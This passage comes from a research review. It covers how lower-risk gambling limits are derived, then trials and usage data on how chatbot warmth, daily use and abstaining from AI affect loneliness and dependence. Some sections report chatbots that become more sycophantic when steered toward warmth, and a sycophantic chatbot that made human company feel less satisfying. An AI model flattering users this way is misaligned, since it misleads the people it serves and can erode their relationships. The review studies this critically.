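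The original J-shaped curve now looks largely like an artefact, but the true shape is still uncertain. Kesaite and colleagues found only seven studies of gambling risk curves published since 2010, and only two of them used exact amounts. They criticise the equal spacing of bands, but also note that the four-country study's statistical technique reduces the influence of extreme values, so it could underestimate harm among the heaviest gamblers.

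### How researchers derive a lower-risk limit

A lower-risk limit is a published level of consumption above which harm becomes markedly more common. To find one, researchers calculate the sensitivity and specificity of many possible cut-offs. Sensitivity is the share of harmed people who consume more than the cut-off, and specificity is the share of unharmed people who don't. A low cut-off has high sensitivity and low specificity because almost everyone, harmed or not, consumes more than it.

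A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots, for each cut-off, sensitivity against the share of unharmed people wrongly flagged. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen harmed person gambles more than a randomly chosen unharmed one. An area of 0.5 means that the amount people gamble separates the two groups no better than chance, and an area of 1 means that it separates them perfectly.

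Most researchers then choose the cut-off with the highest Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. These are the results for the 5,000 invented gamblers:

| Cut-off for yearly loss | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden index |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 93% | 21% | 0.14 |
| $100 | 84% | 42% | 0.26 |
| $200 | 70% | 62% | 0.33 |
| $500 | 46% | 82% | 0.28 |

The method gives a limit of $200, and the area under the curve is 0.70, which gambling researchers usually count as moderate accuracy. But the invented risk rises in a straight line, so there is no threshold at $200. When risk rises with consumption, the Youden index is highest at about the point where a person's risk equals the sample average, whatever the shape of the curve, so finding a limit this way is not evidence of a threshold.

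The limit also depends on who is in the sample. If the top band contained 3,000 people instead of 1,000, the average risk would go up and the limit would move from $200 to $500, although no individual's risk had changed.

The best-known limits come from *Lower-risk gambling limits* (Hodgins, Young and colleagues, 2022), which applied the same method to 11 data sets from eight Western countries. It found higher risk among people who gambled on at least five to eight days a month, played at least three to four types of game, or spent more than 1–3% of household income. The Canadian guideline that followed uses the cautious end of each range. It advises people to gamble no more than 1% of household income, on no more than four days a month, and to avoid regularly playing more than two types of game.

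The agreement between countries is encouraging, but Hodgins and colleagues excluded any analysis with an area under the curve below 0.70, or below 0.60 for surveys that followed people over time, so the limits come from cases in which the amount of gambling predicted harm fairly well. Most of their risk curves had a visible point where harm rose sharply, but they write that risk begins to increase at any level of gambling, and they don't present the limits as safe amounts.

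Choosing a cut-off also requires judging whether it is worse to miss people who are harmed or to flag people who are not. Dowling, Youssef and colleagues (2021), in *The Development of Empirically Derived Australian Low-Risk Gambling Limits*, used three rules to derive limits from surveys in Tasmania and the Australian Capital Territory. When they weighted sensitivity and specificity equally, the spending limit was AU$380–615 a year. It fell to AU$115–169 when they favoured sensitivity and rose to AU$1,380–2,306 when they favoured specificity, a roughly tenfold difference from the same survey data.

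Dowling and colleagues argue that harming someone who followed the advice is much worse than warning someone who didn't need it. Currie's team favoured specificity in *Deriving low risk gambling limits from longitudinal data* (2017), which drew partly on a five-year study of people in Alberta. They were concerned that too many false alarms would make the limits less credible. Even when sensitivity and specificity were weighted equally, only 7–12% of the Australian gamblers who exceeded a limit were experiencing harm. False alarms are common because fewer than 4% of all the gamblers in those surveys were harmed, so even a modest error rate among the rest wrongly flags many people.

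In Norway, the areas under the curve ranged from 0.55 to 0.68, so none would have met the 0.70 standard that Hodgins and colleagues set for one-off surveys. The time limit was 72–83 minutes a month and identified only 50–56% of the harmed customers.

*Striving Towards National Lower-Risk Gambling Guidelines* (Dowling, Wennberg and colleagues, 2025) found areas under the curve of 0.67–0.77 in Sweden, but its limits were much higher, at 8–16 days and 6–15 hours of gambling a month and 5% of personal income after tax. The team had recruited about 59% of its 705 participants through treatment services, a helpline or self-help groups, and almost half had a gambling disorder. Participants with a severe disorder averaged 117 hours of gambling in a month, compared with about three hours for recreational and at-risk gamblers. Heavy gamblers raise the cut-off, as in the invented example, and the team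 warns that the limits may not suit the general population.

The range for time is especially wide. Earlier population surveys summarised in the Swedish study gave limits of 400–454 minutes a year, or about 33–38 minutes a month. The lowest Swedish limit is more than nine times as high. A time limit for chatbots set by this method could therefore differ greatly depending on whether the data came from a survey of ordinary users or a sample recruited in clinics.

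A stricter test of a limit is whether it predicts future harm. *A Longitudinal Investigation of Lower-Risk Gambling Limits in the Canadian National Study* (2024) found limits for future harm that were close to the earlier ones for days (once a week) and types of game (two). But the spending limit was 3.4–6.4% of household income instead of 1%.

Alcohol researchers sometimes decide how much risk is tolerable and then find the level of drinking that produces it, a method that doesn't need a bend in the curve. The Australian team explains that Australia's 2020 drinking guidelines used a standard of 1 in 100, and that such standards usually refer to the lifetime chance of dying from an alcohol-related condition. Markham and colleagues want gambling guidelines to use this method too. It makes the value judgement explicit, but it needs a good estimate of risk at each level of consumption, and experts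 may still disagree. Hodgins and colleagues cite a review of drinking guidelines in 68 countries in which the daily limit for men ranged from 16 to 60 grams of alcohol.

### Slot machines and lottery tickets

People who lose the same amount of money may face different risks depending on what they play. In the four-country study, losses on slot machines explained 20–26% of the variation in problem-gambling scores in Australia, Finland and Norway, but only 4% in Canada. Losses on lotteries explained 2–4% in every country. Researchers usually attribute the difference to the design of slot machines, which allow very fast play and pay out at short intervals. In the terms used for AI, slot machines have a higher intensity, because a player can place hundreds of bets in an hour, while someone with a lottery ticket may wait days for one result.

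The Norwegian records also show a link between online casino games and harm. Among customers who stayed below every limit, 10.4% of those who reported harm had played these games, compared with 4.5% of those who reported none. The harmed group was also younger, about 36 on average compared with 42, so the games may not explain the whole difference in harm.

In the Swedish data, people who played slots had about eight times the odds of harm, after adjustment for the other games they played. The odds ratio fell to 1.28 when the researchers also adjusted for how much people gambled, which suggests that slots are linked to harm largely because people gamble more on them. The questionnaire also asked about types of gambling with negative consequences, so the measure of exposure already included some of the harm.

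Markham and colleagues conclude that a single limit for all gambling is probably inappropriate. Hodgins and colleagues defend a single limit for practical reasons: people who play slots usually play other games too, few surveys record which game caused the harm, and one limit is easier to remember. They suggest adding a warning about the riskiest games. Anyone setting time limits for chatbots would also have to choose between a single limit and separate limits for different uses.

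### Protecting heavy gamblers or reducing everyone's gambling

The shape of the risk curve affects which gamblers should cut down. If the curve is linear, losing $100 less reduces risk by the same amount for everyone. The same cut reduces risk most for heavy gamblers if the curve is J-shaped and for light gamblers if it is r-shaped, although heavy gamblers can cut their losses by much more than $100.

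The Reno model, an influential 2004 framework for "responsible gambling", assumes that safe levels of gambling are possible, so regulators should concentrate on people with problems and leave social gamblers alone. Markham's team instead compares gambling to smoking. In The Conversation, they argue that policy should reduce everyone's use of slot machines, because they found no level at which extra losses carried no extra risk.

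The case for reducing everyone's gambling also draws on the prevention paradox, an idea from the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose. A large number of people at low risk can produce more cases of harm than a small number at high risk. A measure that greatly benefits a population may therefore do little for most people in it.

In Norway, about 9,500 of the customers reported harm, and roughly a third of them had stayed below every limit, so a programme aimed only at people above the limits would have missed them. The pattern is similar for spending. Kesaite and colleagues describe a 2022 survey by Grönroos and colleagues in which 4.2% of gamblers accounted for half of all spending. This group included only 46% of the people with gambling problems, and most of its members did not have one.

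These counts give all harms equal weight, which probably exaggerates the paradox. In the eight-country analysis, someone who "sometimes" felt guilty about gambling counted as emotionally harmed. If the worst harms, such as bankruptcy or suicide, are concentrated among heavy gamblers, weighting cases by severity would strengthen the argument for protecting that group first.

Supporters of population-wide measures also cite the total consumption model, in which harm in a population rises and falls with total consumption. In a 2019 review by Ingeborg Rossow, 11 of 12 gambling studies fitted the model. This is weaker support than it sounds, because some correlation is almost guaranteed when a few heavy gamblers account for much of the total. The total can then hardly change much unless their gambling changes too.

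Changes in policy are more informative. In 2006 Norway stopped slot machines from accepting banknotes, a restriction that applied to everyone. Young people then gambled less often, and the fall occurred at low, intermediate and high levels of gambling. There was no comparison group, so other changes at the time could explain part of the fall.

Sweden's alcohol rationing, which lasted from 1919 to 1955, mainly restricted the heaviest drinkers because each person had an individual ration. Heavy drinking could therefore vary less than total consumption. Kesaite and colleagues expect strict individual limits on gambling to have a similar effect. They recommend combining measures for everyone with measures for high-risk groups.

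Funding matters here because the idea that moderate gambling is safe suits the industry. A charity financed by Quebec's state gambling corporation paid for the eight-country and Norwegian analyses, and Jonsson has worked as a consultant for Norsk Tipping. Markham and colleagues report no funding from the gambling industry. Jonsson and colleagues still found customers at risk at every level of gambling and recommended reducing harm for all of them, which was not the most convenient conclusion for Norsk Tipping.

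### Non-drinkers, moderate screen users and frequent checkers

The dip in alcohol's J-curve depends heavily on who counts as a non-drinker. Some people stop drinking because they are ill, and many early studies grouped them with people who had never drunk. Suppose 10% of lifelong abstainers, 10% of light drinkers and 20% of former drinkers die within a decade. If the non-drinkers in a study are half lifelong abstainers and half former drinkers, 15% of them die, and light drinking appears to cut the death rate by a third even though it has no effect. Studies that separate the two groups tend to find a smaller benefit, and sometimes none. Light chatbot use could look beneficial for the same reason if the non-users include people who quit because chatbots made them feel worse.

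Screen-time researchers have reported a similar curve. In 2017 the psychologists Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein published a survey of about 120,000 English 15-year-olds, in which well-being was highest among moderate users of screens. For smartphones, well-being peaked at about two hours of use on a weekday. The differences were small, and the comparison has the same weakness as the alcohol studies, because teenagers who never use screens may be unusual in other ways, such as poverty, illness or strict parental control.

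More recent work suggests that total time may be the wrong measure for some outcomes. *Stop Fiddling With Your Phone and Go Offline* (Lassila, Aledavood and colleagues, 2026) tracked phone and computer use among 277 adults in Germany for seven months, and surveyed them four times about information overload, the feeling of having more to process than they could manage. The most overloaded people tended to use their devices in short, repeated bursts. Total time on a phone predicted overload only weakly, and time on a desktop computer did not predict it. *How often you check your phone matters more than how long* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the link between phone use and overload was concentrated in the morning.

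*New psychology research reveals the cognitive cost of smartphone notifications* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which a notification disrupted people's concentration for about seven seconds. Here too, the number of notifications and the frequency of checking predicted the disruption better than daily screen time did.

A study of chatbot use that recorded only minutes would miss any effect of frequent checking. But frequent checking may be partly a result of feeling overloaded, since Lassila and colleagues found that people who felt more overloaded used their devices in a more fragmented way the next day.

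## Trials that set or removed people's exposure to AI

Random assignment can show whether heavy chatbot use causes loneliness or results from it, but researchers have rarely randomised how long people use a chatbot. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, for example, participants chose how long to use it. Other trials have randomised how warm a chatbot is, whether people talk to one at all, or whether existing users stop for two weeks.

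### How a steering vector sets the warmth of a chatbot

The largest of these trials, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, used Llama-3.1-70B, a language model that anyone can download and modify. Llama turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which pass through a series of layers before a reply comes out. A steering vector is another list of the same length. The researchers multiplied it by a number λ (lambda) and added the result to the activations at one layer:

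new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

Suppose there were only two activations, 2.0 and 5.0, and the vector was (0.4, −0.2). At λ = +0.5 the model would continue with 2.2 and 4.9, and at λ = −1 with 1.6 and 5.2. At λ = 0 the model behaves normally.

To find a vector that controlled relationship-seeking, the researchers used language models to write roughly 16,000 training examples. Each example paired a warm reply and a distant reply to the same message. A warm reply might make a joke, express emotion or claim to have had a similar experience. Training then adjusted the vector until adding it made the warm replies more likely and subtracting it made the distant ones more likely.

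A written instruction to be friendly would have been simpler, but users can override it. The researchers tested this with requests such as "act more like a tool" partway through a conversation. Chatbots given a written instruction shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point. In a separate calibration study, 297 people saw the model as steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, and noticed little loss of coherence when λ was between −1 and +1.

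The vector also changed sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them. Scores on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = +1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the main trial used. People who got a warmer model therefore probably got a more sycophantic one too, and the trial can't fully separate the effects of warmth and sycophancy.

For the main trial, the researchers recruited a sample of 2,028 UK adults that matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. They randomly assigned each person to one of five settings (−1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1), to emotional topics or debates about UK policy, and to a model with or without a memory of earlier conversations. Participants talked to the model for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. About 91% of those who started the conversations reached the end, and dropout did not differ between the groups. In a companion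 study, another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey after a month without contact.

### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but a long-term smoker may crave cigarettes while barely enjoying them. The steering researchers looked for a similar split among chatbot users, because people who keep returning to something they enjoy less and less may be growing dependent on it.

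They measured liking by asking participants after each conversation how engaging and likeable the model was. They measured wanting by asking every Friday how strongly participants agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were over, which the researchers call separation distress. All ratings in this table use a 0 to 100 scale. "Warm" means a λ of +0.5 or +1, and "cold" means −0.5 or −1.

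| Rating | Average difference, warm minus cold | Change over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | Warm models' advantage fell from 11 points to 4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | Difference stayed about the same |
| Separation distress | +6.0 | Rose in both groups, slightly faster with warm models |
| Feeling understood by the model | +10.3 | Fell in both groups, slightly faster with warm models |

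Boredom with the warm models accounts for only about half of their lost advantage. Their engagement ratings fell by 0.17 points per session, while the cold models' ratings rose by 0.19. Companies often train chatbots on people's preferences after a single conversation, when warmth appeals most. The researchers therefore think such training overestimates how much warmth people will want in the long run.

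The evidence that wanting grew is weaker. Separation distress rose by an average of 1.9 points a week across all the settings, and the difference between the warmest and coldest settings widened by about 1.2 points a week, which was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). Most of the overall rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the model. Since 93% of them agreed that they had enjoyed the study, some may have been sad that it was ending. That could explain the rise in every group, but it doesn't easily explain why distress was higher with the warm models.

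The study also included a measure that didn't depend on what people said about their feelings. At the end, participants were told that the servers were about to shut down and were offered a chance to say goodbye to the model. Saying goodbye took time and earned no extra pay, but 44% did it. The odds were twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single session. But goodbyes were also common at the coldest setting, so the warm and cold groups did not differ significantly overall. About 16% of the people who said goodbye to the coldest model felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2–3.5% at the other settings.

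Warm models also increased people's interest in seeking AI companionship in future by 5.8 points. For this and most measures of liking and attachment, the effect was largest at +0.5 and smaller at +1. The researchers compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at a robot that looks almost human. A chatbot that claims to have had human experiences may put people off in a similar way. The trial tested only five settings, so the peak could be anywhere between 0 and +1.

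Ordinary chatbots may already be close to the level of warmth that produces the most attachment. Among 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, newer models tended to be warmer, and the median 2025 model scored about as relationship-seeking as Llama at λ = +0.28. A rule that banned only the most extreme warmth could push companies towards the level that produces the most attachment.

### One extra person in 23

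An average fall in liking and an average rise in wanting could come from different people. The researchers therefore fitted separate trends in liking and separation distress for each participant, then grouped participants by the direction of both trends.

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting rose | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Wanting fell | 13.8% | 18.1% |

They treat the 23.0% who wanted the model more while liking it less as showing signs of dependency. To describe how much warmth contributed, they calculated the number needed to harm, which is how many people must receive an exposure for one more of them to be affected:

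number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk with the exposure − risk without it)

The trial's odds ratio of 1.28 implies that roughly 25% of people with warm models showed the pattern, compared with 21% of people with cold ones. The difference is about 4.3 percentage points, or one extra person showing the pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm model instead of a cold one. The number was also 23 for emotional topics compared with political ones. It was 11 for people who discussed emotional topics with a warm model compared with people who discussed politics with a cold one (roughly 27% and 18%).

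These numbers are less alarming than the word "harm" suggests, because someone could fit the pattern by feeling a little sadder each Friday and finding the model a little less engaging, without losing sleep or failing to cut down. Part of the difference between the groups may also be due to boredom. Warm models became less engaging on average, so more of their users would be counted as liking the model less even if warmth had no effect on wanting.

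The estimated number needed to harm, 23, is also imprecise. The researchers used a one-sided test, which looks only for an increase in risk, and got a p-value of 0.025. A two-sided test would give about 0.05, so the data are compatible with a much larger number, meaning a much smaller increase in risk.

### Well-being after a month of conversations

Participants completed questionnaires on depression, anxiety, general well-being, loneliness and social contact before and after the month. The researchers combined the answers into scores for emotional health and social health. The model's warmth had no detectable effect on either score. The difference between warm and cold models was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10).

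Those intervals are narrow enough to rule out a large average benefit or harm from warmth over four weeks. But people using warm and cold models were asked to talk for the same amount of time, so comparing them can't show whether the time itself helped or harmed them.

People who discussed emotional matters ended with slightly lower emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations, than people who discussed politics. Those who discussed politics had better emotional health than people who had talked to the model only once, while those who discussed emotional matters had about the same. The researchers suggest that a month of emotional conversations was more a missed opportunity than a direct harm.

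This conclusion relies on a non-randomised comparison. Both samples came from the same recruitment website, but people who sign up for a month of daily sessions may differ from people who sign up for a single session. The effect of warmth within each study is better evidence, because each study randomised it. A month with a warm model increased people's interest in future AI companionship and their belief that AI systems are conscious, while a single session did neither, which suggests that repeated exposure matters.

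However, the single-session group answered those questions a month after their conversation, while the others answered on their last day, so a single session might have had an effect that faded. The goodbye task avoids this problem because people in both studies did it soon after a conversation. On that task too, warmth had an effect only after repeated exposure, although the effect did not rise steadily with λ.

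The total exposure was also small. Twenty conversations of 5–10 minutes add up to between 1 hour 40 minutes and 3 hours 20 minutes, not counting some short extra tasks. Someone who talks to a chatbot for an hour every evening would pass that total within four days. The trial tested different strengths of a low dose, so it can't show what happens in a seven-hour session or after a year of use.

### Giving people a chatbot to talk to

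Several smaller trials have randomly assigned people to a daily chatbot conversation or another activity. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to chat with Replika, a companion app, or play word games such as Wordle. Participants had to spend at least 10 minutes a day on their task for 21 days and prove it with screenshots. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships. The Replika users felt a stronger desire for company and support after one and two weeks, but not after three.

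The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a similar trial at the university. For two weeks, 296 first-year students either chatted daily with a supportive chatbot called Sam, texted another student they didn't know, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Students felt less negative after talking to Sam than after journaling, but only those who texted another student became less lonely. The trial detected no harm from the chatbot.

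Trials of this size can easily miss small effects. With about 78 people in each group, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.45 standard deviations, which is far larger than the effects on well-being in the steering trial. The results make a large rise in loneliness from 10 minutes of use a day unlikely, at least for typical volunteers, but they can't exclude a rise of 0.1 standard deviations.

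The evidence on whether more AI use increases dependence is mixed. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) asked 89 people to discuss personal matters with ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi for at least 10 minutes a day over five weeks, while 60 others used AI as they normally would. Participants' agreement that they felt attached to the chatbot rose by 61% in the group assigned daily conversations and 28% in the group using AI as normal, but dependence scores rose by about 9% in both.

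People can plausibly become attached to an AI without depending on it, but both estimates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the extra rise in attachment was 2 to 64 percentage points, and the interval for dependence was −12 to +10. About a quarter of the participants dropped out, and most of the research team worked at Microsoft, which makes Copilot.

*How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes* (Ho, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared friendly conversation with a chatbot to journaling. The 52 participants, recruited at a university in Singapore, talked to ChatGPT as a friend for five minutes an evening over five days and wrote a journal on the same schedule for another five days, with a two-day break in between. About half started with each activity. On a dependency scale from 1 to 5, they averaged 2.66 after the chatbot conversations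 and 2.61 after journaling, a difference well within chance variation (p = 0.42). A Bayesian analysis favoured no difference by about five to one.

This is weak reassurance, because the whole exposure was about 25 minutes. The design could also hide any dependence on ChatGPT that outlasted the two-day break, because participants who chatted first would have carried it into their journaling week, making the two weeks look more alike. The team took no measurements before the experiment, so they couldn't check whether scores had risen in both weeks. They also lost 34 of the 86 people they recruited, including 15 who didn't follow the instructions or missed a survey.

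Participants had slightly lower self-esteem after chatting with the chatbot than after journaling (2.63 and 2.72 on a four-point scale). But self-esteem was one of ten exploratory measures, and ten independent tests at the usual 5% significance level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive. Even if the difference is real, journaling may have raised self-esteem without the chatbot lowering it.

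Whether people continued after the trials ended is a more practical measure of wanting. Four weeks after their study, Guingrich and Graziano found that 22% of the Replika group had kept using the app for at least a while, compared with 62% of the word-game group. In UBC's trial, students who had talked to Sam were less likely to continue than those who had texted a person, but more likely than those who had kept a journal.

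A chatbot therefore seems less habit-forming than Wordle but more habit-forming than a one-sentence diary, which is some evidence that companion chatbots don't quickly make most people dependent. The trials provide little evidence about the people most at risk, because they gave a chatbot to volunteers who might never have looked for one, and dependence may develop mainly among people who seek one out.

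A chatbot can also affect relationships without taking much time away from them. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomised 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot discussed personal topics with it every other day. Participants with the sycophantic chatbot spent no less time with other people, but they were less satisfied with those interactions than participants with the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). This was probably because, according to an analysis of participants' ratings, the sycophantic chatbot made them feel almost as understood as their friends and family did, so human company seemed less special.

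Ibrahim and colleagues found that people felt slightly more understood by the sycophantic and neutral chatbots as the weeks passed, whereas in the steering trial this feeling declined. The trials used different chatbots, and one team asked participants after every session while the other asked once a week. People may also tire of jokes and simulated emotion sooner than they tire of agreement. Researchers can't yet assume that feelings towards a chatbot always strengthen or always fade with repeated use.

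### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to go without AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked more than 30 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT histories, which would reveal messages they had sent from a phone.

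Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group (p = 0.03). This is a small effect, roughly enough to move a person of average loneliness to the 46th percentile. The 14-day group also reported more social support and interacted with more people in person. Their advantage in daily social contact grew over the two weeks, which suggests they changed their habits gradually.

Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so giving up a simulated friend can't explain the finding. Only 7.7% of written answers mentioned asking relatives or colleagues questions that participants would otherwise have put to ChatGPT. About 42% described better social interactions, and another 42% reported little or no change.

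The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the break ended (β = −0.16, p = 0.02). This doesn't show that the benefit grew, even though the estimate is larger than the one during the break. The two estimates come from different statistical models, and only 442 of the original 625 people answered the later survey (76% of the 14-day group and 66% of the one-day group). If those who dropped out of the one-day group were less lonely than those who stayed, the comparison would exaggerate the benefit.

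By the end of the break, 14% of the 14-day group and 26% of the one-day group had already dropped out. Zhao and colleagues reweighted those earlier results to allow for this difference and got similar estimates. However, reweighting can correct only for characteristics that the team recorded, so some bias from dropout may remain.

Participants also knew how long they had gone without AI and may have expected to feel better for it. Those in the 14-day group earned an $80 bonus for complying, compared with $5.71 in the other group. If expectations or money explained the result on loneliness, mood would probably have improved too, but the trial found no significant effect on emotional state or broader psychological well-being, either during the break or two weeks later. This makes a specific social effect more believable, but it also means the trial doesn't support a general claim that giving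 up AI makes people happier.

Why the effect lasted is unclear. At the follow-up, the 14-day group reported spending much less time on AI than the one-day group. But the ChatGPT records that 326 people shared showed no significant difference between the groups in minutes, messages or sessions. The records may have been too variable to show a modest reduction, or people who had recently given up AI may have underestimated how much they were using it again. If their use had returned to normal, the lasting benefit would have to come from something other than reduced use, such as friendships they had revived during the break.

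The participants were not typical of all users either. Zhao and colleagues accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those who depended on it most. Such people might gain more from a break, or find it much harder. OpenAI funded the payments to participants but had no role in the analysis, and the findings do little to promote ChatGPT.

### Minutes a day and years of use

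Zhao and colleagues found that the number of minutes people said they used AI each day did not predict how much their loneliness fell when they took a break from ChatGPT (β = 0.002, p = 0.97). If every minute with ChatGPT added the same amount of loneliness, someone who normally used it for two hours a day would gain eight times as much from a break as someone who used it for 15 minutes.

This result is far from proof that minutes don't matter. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of very roughly −0.09 to +0.09, and the average benefit of the break was only 0.10, so the trial could have missed a moderate gradient. The minutes were self-reported, and reporting errors would have flattened any gradient. Everyone in the trial also used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, so if the dose-response curve has a plateau, the whole sample may already have been on it.

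Time spent using AI may also be a poor measure of how much human contact it replaces. Someone might spend 30 seconds asking ChatGPT a question when asking a colleague might have led to lunch together. If so, how often people turn to AI instead of a person would predict loneliness better than how long they use it.

People who had owned a ChatGPT account for longer did benefit more from the break, with a larger fall in loneliness (β = −0.109, p = 0.02). Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time, so giving it up changes more of their day. The result fits the idea that cumulative exposure matters more than daily use. But an old account may have sat unused for months, and because the trial randomised only the break, people who signed up early may differ from later users in their jobs, age or enthusiasm for technology.

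To draw a dose-response curve for minutes of use, researchers would have to randomly assign people to several daily amounts. A trial that compares final scores needs about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.10 standard deviations. If stopping completely had an effect of that size and loneliness rose in a straight line with use, halving people's minutes would have half the effect, and detecting it would take about 6,300 people in each group. Measuring each person several times would reduce these numbers, but even the steering trial had only about 400 people at each setting.

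## Usage records from trials and from deployed chatbots

Most data on minutes of use come from people who chose how long to talk. Computer logs measure that time more accurately than memory does, but they don't record why one person talked for 25 minutes and another for five.

### Minutes that participants chose in the MIT–OpenAI trial

Fang and colleagues' trial, published in March 2025, randomised voice and topic but not time spent with the chatbot, so its evidence on time spent is observational. The team, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the study. They excluded anyone who missed the daily task three days running, returned surveys late or barely used the chatbot. The results therefore describe people who used the chatbot regularly for a month in return for $100.

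Most participants did little more than the required five minutes a day. The average was 5.3 minutes, and individual averages ranged from 1.0 to 27.7 minutes. The group who typed averaged 4.4 minutes, below the minimum, even though the daily survey locked its next page for five minutes. The team's formula for estimating time tends to undercount, which probably explains some of the shortfall.

People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier than lighter users who had started with the same loneliness score. They also had less contact with other people and higher scores for emotional dependence and problematic use. The coefficients for these differences are in scale points per standard deviation of daily use, not per minute. The confidence intervals for the gaps between the text and voice groups imply that one standard deviation was about 2.7 minutes a day.

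| Outcome (range of scale) | Difference per standard deviation of daily use | Per extra minute a day | Compared with the spread of scores at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | +0.034 | +0.013 | 0.04 standard deviations |
| Contact with people (0–5) | −0.054 | −0.020 | 0.06 standard deviations |
| Emotional dependence (1–5) | +0.106 | +0.039 | 0.15 standard deviations |
| Problematic use (1–5) | +0.040 | +0.015 | 0.11 standard deviations |

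*The last two columns are approximate conversions.*

In the correct units, the loneliness figure implies that an hour of use a day would add about 0.8 points on a scale that spans three points. That estimate is an extrapolation, since an hour is more than twice the daily use of the heaviest participant. Misreading the figure as points per minute would give an increase of two points.

"Lonelier" here also means lonelier than other participants. Average loneliness fell by about 0.02 points a week during the trial, or 0.08 points in total, so someone who used ChatGPT for eight minutes a day would still be expected to finish less lonely than they began. It is unknown whether ChatGPT contributed to the fall, because the trial had no group without a chatbot and the time of year could have changed people's social lives.

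The reported precision is doubtful too. The regression tables list 981 observations, but their residual degrees of freedom (4,896) fit a data set with five rows per person. If the analysis treated those rows as separate people, its standard errors could be too small by a factor of up to 2.2. After correcting for that, all four links with time would remain statistically significant, but most of the advantages that Fang and colleagues report for voice over text would not. In their second analysis, which does allow for repeated answers from the same person, there is no reliable difference between voice and text, while all four links with time remain. The link with emotional dependence falls from 0.106 to 0.03, partly because that analysis includes the early weeks as well as the last one.

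Phang and colleagues, who analysed the same trial, also found that people with less social contact at the start went on to use ChatGPT slightly more (r = −0.09). Longer use was then associated with a larger fall in social contact (r = −0.22, or about 5% of the variation between people). Adjusting for starting scores accounts for the first correlation, but not for events during the month. A participant whose relationship ended in the second week might see fewer people and talk to ChatGPT more, and in the regression the fall in social contact would look like an effect of ChatGPT use. The starting scores for dependence and problematic use came from the end of the first week, so the analysis also misses any dependence that developed during that week.

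In the trial, people randomly assigned to an engaging voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, 1.8 minutes more than people assigned to text. If minutes alone made people lonely, the voice group should have ended up slightly lonelier, but combining the coefficients for voice and for time gives a difference in loneliness of about −0.01 points. This is very weak evidence against an effect of time, because 1.8 minutes is a tiny change in dose and voice may have had benefits that offset the extra minutes.

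### Thresholds and heavy use in the trial's data

Fang and colleagues fitted straight lines, which can't reveal a threshold. Suppose five people use a chatbot for 2, 4, 6, 8 and 20 minutes a day, and only the last becomes lonelier, by 0.4 points. The best-fitting line rises by 0.024 points per minute, so it predicts an increase in loneliness 0.14 points larger at eight minutes than at two, although the data show no difference between them.

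Phang and colleagues came closer to a test by dividing participants into ten groups according to their total time. The groups with the highest use had statistically significant falls in social contact and rises in emotional dependence. Either a threshold or a steady increase in effect with use could produce this pattern. Each group had about 98 people, too few to detect a small change, so a steadily increasing effect would reach significance first in the top groups, where it was largest. The top group also covered a much wider range of minutes than the others, because a few people used ChatGPT far more than everyone else.

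Some of that group's results may also come from what its members were doing. Members of the top tenth were most often assigned an engaging voice with no set topic. Among people free to choose their topic, small talk took up a larger share of conversations as total time rose. The same amount of time also went with different outcomes in different groups. With the neutral voice, which the researchers had instructed to be formal and distant, social contact fell more than twice as much per extra minute as it did with text. A single curve for all chatbot use would hide such differences, if they are real.

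The trial contains no information about people who use AI for hours a day. The researchers monitored daily use for extremes and found none. The heaviest participant spent about 13 hours with ChatGPT over the whole month, an average of less than half an hour a day. The trial also can't separate the effects of session length, frequency and cumulative exposure, because the researchers told everyone to talk daily for the same four weeks and used one average for each person in the analysis.

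Even the recorded dose may be wrong for some participants. Participants used accounts created for the study, and 47% had already been using ChatGPT by text at least a few times a week. Someone who used the study account for five minutes a day and a personal one for two hours would count as a light user.

### Emotional cues in three million ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI can also study people who use ChatGPT by choice. Phang and colleagues ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading them. The first set of classifiers checked for broad themes such as loneliness or dependence. When one matched, a second set checked for specific cues, such as a user seeking comfort or ChatGPT using a pet name.

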